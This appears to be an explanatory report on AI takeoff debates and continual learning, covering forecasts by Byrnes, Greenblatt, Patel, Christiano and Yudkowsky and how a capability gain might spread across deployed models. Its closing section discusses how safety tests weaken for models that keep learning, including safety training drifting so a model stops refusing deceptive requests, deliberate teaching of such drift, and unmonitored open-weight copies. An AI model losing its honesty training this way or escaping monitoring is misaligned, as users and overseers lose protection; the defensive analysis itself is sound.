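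In this account, people therefore get no warning from weak early versions. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may well arrive before anyone has released a product based on the new design. Safety tests would also help less, since a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards. A developer with a large lead and good secrecy could slow down on purpose, but Byrnes expects this to add months at best.

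Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but argues that such a powerful design could still be undiscovered, because an idea can be simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find. Researchers were confused about causal inference, the problem of working out what causes what, for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. Byrnes also expects language models to be only ordinary research aids in the search for the next design, like programming libraries or search engines. That looks less likely now that models have helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, since they might also help find a new learning method. If they do, a company with leading models and many chips would be more likely to make the discovery than a small group working alone.

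### Greenblatt's reply and Byrnes's answer

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt accepts for the sake of argument that a very different and more powerful kind of AI is possible, but expects people to build a worse version of it first. Developers might combine that version with language models, which would connect it to existing trends. They would run it on huge clusters before anyone had made it efficient. Greenblatt expects that someone would train a system that automated big parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

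Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means quick development. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to develop it. Although the brain relies less on imitation than language models do, developers could still add imitation to a brain-like design. If they used 10²⁶ operations to train an early version on the best human data, it would be useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, so its rise would be more gradual.

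Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and in Go they became fairly strong by learning from human games. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player, at 2 standard deviations above the median, to a program far beyond any human, at 7.5, would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best people. If that rate held over the same range, the improvement would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

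The length of the delay depends on how much compute the first human-level version takes. Suppose it took 10²⁴ operations. A strongly superhuman version would take 300 times as many, or 3 × 10²⁶, which is about 70 days on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example. If the first version took 10²⁶ operations, the superhuman one would take 3 × 10²⁸, or 19 years on the same chips. Progress would then have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. Greenblatt expects the first version to take a lot of compute, because companies will use their largest clusters as soon as an inefficient version becomes useful. Byrnes expects the design to need little compute by the time it does anything useful. Neither has direct evidence, since nobody has built such a system.

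In the same discussion, Byrnes answered that imitation would probably hold a brain-like system back, because a system that learned by imitation would start repeating a confusing remark, whereas a person would ask what it means. Greenblatt replied that people do learn a lot from others, and that the important question is whether developers can make any use of human data. Byrnes also compared language models to pre-AlphaGo Go programs, which played fairly well until a better method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that if the comparison holds, language models will do a substantial share of human work before the new design arrives, so its arrival would be very different from a sudden breakthrough by a small, obscure project.

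Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If machine-learning researchers usually need thousands of person-years of small improvements to make a method efficient, Greenblatt's slow climb is likely. If they approach the limit of efficiency quickly, a sudden rise is more plausible. Byrnes argues that language models fit the second pattern because, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. In his account, most of the other apparent progress came from better data, cheaper chips and optimizing code for the hardware.

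That total may be too low. Byrnes credits mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of 2 or 3, but Forethought's notes cite two studies that found gains of 7 times and 20 times at large scale. Byrnes considers the history weak evidence in either direction, and expects a brain-like design to need so little data and compute that researchers could improve it much faster than they improved language models. This expectation depends on the assumption that Greenblatt disputes.

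Byrnes's two-year limit also depends on its starting point, which is when the new design does something impressive that language models cannot. As language models improve, that point moves later and closer to superintelligence. A short interval then becomes easier to believe because less progress remains, but language models would already have changed the world a great deal before it began. Byrnes expected the world at that point to look much like that of 2025.

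## Can one addition lift every deployed model at once?

Byrnes expects a sudden rise in capability from a new kind of network, while others expect it from the models already in use. In their scenario, someone finds the missing ingredient, companies add it to their models, and AI improves everywhere within weeks. Reasoning training and the retrofits that need less computing show that such an addition may take little computing, but the size and speed of the rise depend on much more than the computing required.

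### Three things people call a jump

A "jump" can refer to a change in the best model, in the average copy in use, or in AI's effect on the economy, and any one of these can happen without the others.

Suppose the best model scores 160 on some index and the average deployed copy scores 150. The best model's owner adds an ability worth 10 points to all its models, which make up 30% of deployed copies. The top score immediately rises by 10 points, but the average rises by only 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The average gains the other 7 only if the remaining companies add something similar and people stop using older models.

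The economic effect can be smaller still, because AI often does only one step in a longer process. In a debate on AI takeoff, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If bureaucracy took 300 days, an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would shorten the whole process by about 0.3%.

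Economic value can also rise faster than ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel writes that white-collar work has "O-ring dynamics", meaning one weak part can ruin the whole product. If an AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the employer still has to pay a person. Once the AI can do the tenth, it may be worth a full salary.

AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often produce jumps in value for money. In its example, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Gun makers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun has a much higher price and value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. AI companies have known for some time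 that continual learning would be valuable, so they have a similar reason to pay for expensive early versions.

### The case for a jump

A fleet-wide jump from one addition would require four conditions. A single missing capability would have to be holding the models back, and developers would need a cheap way to add it. The first working version would have to be strong, and most deployed models would have to receive it within weeks.

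Patel argued in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that one missing capability, continual learning, holds language models back. Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools from these models, and concluded that large companies had good reason not to use AI more, because the models could not learn the job. Patel estimated that if all AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Solving continual learning, in Patel's view, would therefore bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models".

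That was a forecast about economic value. Patel did not expect the change to come overnight, because companies want to release any advance quickly, and a "broken early version" would give users plenty of warning. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

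*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, published in early 2026, makes the case for a larger jump in ability. An overhang is unused capacity that one further advance could release. The essay describes two strong kinds of memory in current models. The weights contain more knowledge than any person could acquire, and leading models score over 90% on a set of graduate science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 70%. The context window lets a model pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples. But nothing carries what the model learns in the window into the weights. The essay argues that connecting the two could produce "a step change in general capability", because the models already have most of what they need.

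The essay also compares continual learning to the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. That comparison suggests a less dramatic change, since reasoning training produced a modest step followed by faster progress. The essay's forecast depends on the new methods working at scale and on no other major obstacle appearing.

In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Greenblatt estimates how large the overhang could be. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and Greenblatt expected AI companies to soon reach training runs of 10²⁷ operations, or about 3,300 human lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as the most capable people do, using the same amount of computing, companies could make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can match those people on both learning per experience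 and computing used.

### How Patel's forecast changed

By December 2025 Patel was more explicit that continual learning would be solved in stages. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares it to learning from examples in the context window, which GPT-3 showed was possible and useful, and which developers have been improving ever since. Patel expected AI companies to make real progress in 2026 and release something they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

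Patel also expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway lead. Rivals could use a new feature to work out how it was built, then copy it and improve it slightly. Earlier advantages, such as having more users, had done little to reduce competition between AI companies.

The prediction about 2026 has partly come true. Companies now sell agents that improve with use, but these agents store what they learn in notes. Cursor retrains its coding model every few hours, but every user gets the same version.

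In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) predicts that superintelligence will arrive much sooner than Patel would have said earlier in the year, when the estimate would have been most of a decade. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027.

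One reason was AI's progress in mathematics, and another was its growing role in AI research. In one summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

In December 2025 Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would find the algorithm for AGI. Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, but now expects a different route to general AI. Programs can measure many of the results of AI research, so a narrow system could become very good at it. That system could then make as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and produce AI with more general abilities.

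Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had made a similar argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI could do the work of the best programmers, research would speed up so much that an advance that had seemed due in 2032 might come later that same year. Continual learning could still arrive in stages, but they might be only weeks apart, which would look like a jump to someone who tried a new model twice a year.

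### Does one lack hold the models back?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, distinguishes two abilities that people call continual learning. One is a very long memory, which would let an agent work with everything it had seen without losing much quality. The other is learning new skills, as a person does when starting a job. Nesov thought the long memory was more likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Learning a job would probably need reinforcement learning on the obscure problems a particular agent faces. If the first product sold as continual learning provides only the long memory, even the extra revenue might be modest.

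The results from *Continual Learning Bench* fit this distinction, since the best system got better at keeping track of facts but hardly improved at skills such as poker.

Past experience also suggests that one addition won't be enough. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, people once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough for AGI. Models now have all three to a large extent, yet they still cannot do most knowledge work without people. Patel predicted that by 2030 continual learning would have improved a lot and AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but something else would clearly be missing.

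Suppose a model's usefulness in a job equals the lowest of its scores on three abilities: 3 for learning, 5 for judgement and 6 for reliability. An addition that raises learning to 9 would raise usefulness only to 5, because judgement would then be the weakest ability. The economic effect would be much smaller than the improvement in learning.

Learning on the job may involve more than one missing ability. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site distinguishes on-the-job learning from sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example. A model might update its weights continually and still need thousands of corrections to learn what a new employee learns from one.

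In some cases, the missing piece may only be a convenient product. Greenblatt thinks simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks Patel describes, and that an AI could probably run the training itself. Nobody offered this as an easy feature when Greenblatt wrote in 2025. A company that did could help many people with similar tasks, but it would not be adding a new component of intelligence.

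### Could developers install the fix cheaply?

Developers have made some comparable changes at low cost, such as DeepSeek's reasoning training and the addition of Hope's learning parts to Llama 3. But both teams had suitable training data.

A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that data is the biggest bottleneck for continual learning. The long texts that developers use for training are mostly books, PDFs and shorter passages joined together, which rarely show anyone learning from failure. The commenter suggests that Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on data that shows this kind of learning.

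The commenter suggests three solutions. Developers could collect better data, which would be expensive, or design an architecture that tends to learn from experience even without such examples. They could also use reinforcement learning on tasks that reward such learning, but this is slow, and suitable tasks are scarce. All three could take much longer than the final retrofit. A company that had the data could add the ability to each of its new models fairly quickly, but competitors would have to gather their own data or find a way to copy the result.

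### How strong would the first version be?

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to develop than the full version, so someone will usually develop it first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely intelligent AI would already change the world a great deal. Christiano therefore expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

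For continual learning, this suggests that a model that can learn for a week will come before one that can learn for years. In *AI 2027*, developers first fine-tune their models on new experience every week, then every day, and later find a more elegant method. Cursor already updates Composer more than once a day.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that an earlier version may exist without being nearly as useful. Before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, there was a pile that almost did, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky argues that a system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

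Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build nuclear plants or spaceships, while companies try directly to make AI useful, so they would notice and improve a partly useful version. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that a small change to a brain can produce many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

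Both points could apply to a model that learns on the job. Suppose an agent gains one day's worth of lessons every working day but also forgets a fraction *f* of what it knew before. After *n* days, the amount it retains is

(1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*) / *f*.

The table shows the result in days' worth of lessons.

| Share forgotten each day | After 30 days | After 250 days | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
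| 10% | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 26 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 221 | 1,000 |

Reducing daily forgetting from 10% to 1% lets an agent eventually retain ten times as much. This supports Yudkowsky, because a technical improvement that seemed minor in a short test could decide whether an agent was ever worth employing. But after 30 days, the better agent has retained less than three times as much as the worse one, because it still has to do the work before it can learn from it. An employer would therefore see the better agent improve over months, even if its developer had solved forgetting in a single step.

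The evidence so far fits Christiano's view better. Developers have released several weak forms of continual learning, and retrofitting the Llama models reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. This doesn't rule out a later threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

A gradual process may also be over soon. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's November 2026 estimate of a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. Even if weaker versions come first, people can still have little time to prepare.

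### How quickly could the fleet take it up?

Software is easy to copy, so one good AI system can soon become millions. AI Impacts argues that copying alone doesn't create a jump, because each new copy usually replaces something only slightly worse. If someone writes a better audio player, millions of people can install it, but they already have players that are nearly as good, so they are in no hurry to switch. If the new program were suddenly far better than anything before it, copying would spread that jump more widely.

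In another of the group's examples, the number of people using the latest version of an operating system rises sharply on the day of its release, but the total number of operating system users does not, nor does any measure of operating system performance. Likewise, a company can move every customer to a new model in one day without much improving the average copy.

The argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI models that run in a company's data centre, because the company can change the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas an audio player's owner has to install the new one. If the addition were a large improvement, the company's average copy could improve almost immediately.

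Companies tend to release new abilities in stages so that they can find faults and see how much computing power customers use. The first reasoning models, for instance, took months to spread from one company to another, and most were separate products that customers had to choose.

A shortage of chips could slow things further. A model that updates all its weights needs about three times as much computing to learn from text as to process it normally. If a company moves a share *s* of its work to such a model, and the extra cost applies to all of that work, its total need for chips becomes

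1 + 2*s*

times what it was. With 20% more chips, the company could move only 10% of its work. Moving everything would take three times as many chips. Updating fewer weights would cost less, and Nesov expects the first methods to change perhaps a hundredth of the weights or fewer. Even so, sets of weights for individual users would make it harder to serve many people together.

Chips are also unevenly distributed. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies could widely offer an addition that needs a lot of computing power, while smaller ones might have to limit it to their best-paying customers.

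A fix inside the weights works in only one model, so a company that sells five models might have to install it five times or retire some of them.

An addition could spread differently among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. If someone published a cheap retrofit for a popular model, thousands of groups could install it within days without asking the original developer. But nobody can update all the downloaded copies centrally, so some owners would install the retrofit at once and others never would.

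*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the best reason to expect fast adoption despite all this. Hiring a person is slow and risky because employers cannot easily tell who is good. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could order another copy of one that had already worked well. Patel concludes that businesses would adopt human-like AI workers much faster than most technology. This is plausible if the AI can fully replace a worker. But if the first version can learn only some parts of some jobs, employers will still have to work out where to use it.

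### Copies that share what they learn

In its argument about copying, AI Impacts assumes that the number of copies doesn't affect how good each one is. That is true of audio players but might not be true of models that learn. In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes AIs that do different jobs across the economy and combine what they learn, so that one model is in effect learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could produce a superintelligence quickly, even without better algorithms.

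One way would be to collect lessons from many agents and train a central model on them. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to Patel that agents could send experience from their work back to a "hive mind", which would distil it in batches. Each agent could carry a general core and the skills for its own job.

A million copies each working 8 hours a day would produce 8 million hours of experience daily, or 4,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. If only 1% of that is useful and shareable, it still amounts to 40 working years, about one person's whole career. Split equally among 500 occupations, that is 160 hours each, or four weeks of full-time work. At that rate, the model would gain a year's experience in every occupation in 12 or 13 days.

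The result could be a steep rise with no sudden jump on any one day. Suppose a broad measure of AI ability had been rising by 6 points a year, and pooled learning raised the rate to 3 points a month. After three months, the measure would have gained 9 points, or 18 months of progress at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, it would be 15 months ahead of the old trend. After a year, it would be five years ahead.

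The 1% figure is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. Much of what people learn at work is specific to one employer, such as which client dislikes phone calls or why an old program must stay in place. Other companies have little use for this knowledge, and employers may refuse to share it. But it is also the kind of knowledge that Patel finds missing in current models. Pooling would help most with skills common to many workplaces.

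Copies would also learn many of the same things. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* predicts that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less. If each copy has a probability *p* of meeting a particular lesson on a given day, the chance that at least one of *N* copies meets it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If one copy meets a lesson once in 1,000 days on average, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of finding it on the first day, and a million copies are almost certain to. If the lesson comes up once in 10 million days, the chance is about 0.01% for a thousand copies and 9.5% for a million. The extra 999,000 copies therefore help mainly with rare events. That help might be very valuable in medicine or aircraft maintenance, but less so in routine office work.

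A large fleet can also make up for slow learning. A commenter on the same essay imagines an AI system that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. Together, the copies could learn new jobs faster than people do. This works only for activities that many copies can try. The commenter gives war as an exception, because nobody can send each copy to fight a different war.

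Cursor's Composer, the nearest existing example, improved only slightly in one trial. Small gains can add up if they continue, and a better learner would get more from the same experience. Greenblatt also warns that learning efficiently from each experience may take a lot of computing, so a company might collect 40 working years of useful experience a day but be unable to train on it that fast.

### Testing models that change after release

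Safety tests usually apply to a particular set of weights, so if the weights change after release, the results describe an earlier version. A model that changed every five hours would go through 67 versions during a two-week test.

The changes could also weaken safety training that once worked. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model might classify things differently as it learned. For example, a model trained to refuse requests that involve deception might stop refusing if it later learned to classify a certain kind of deception as ordinary sales work, even though nobody had trained it to be less honest. Someone could also try to teach it this deliberately, through conversations that each looked harmless.

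Developers would therefore have to do more of their checking while people were using the model. The essay recommends monitoring models in use, limiting what they can change about themselves and investigating failures. For example, a company could keep most weights frozen and store new learning in a separate adapter. One commenter suggests that a removable adapter might help preserve the model's original abilities, but is unsure how well this would work. Removing the adapter would also remove the useful things the model had learned, so a company might hesitate to do it over a minor fault.

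Pooled learning would spare a company from testing a separate version for every user, but any fault the company missed would reach everyone. Whether learning was pooled or private, testers would need to find out both what a model could do at release and what it could learn afterwards. They might let it practise a dangerous skill in a controlled setting and measure how quickly it improved.

Open-weight models would be the hardest to supervise because their developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or undo harmful changes to them. If someone found a cheap way to make such a model keep learning, the developer's original safety tests would be weak evidence of how the altered copies behave, and nobody would have a list of who was running them.
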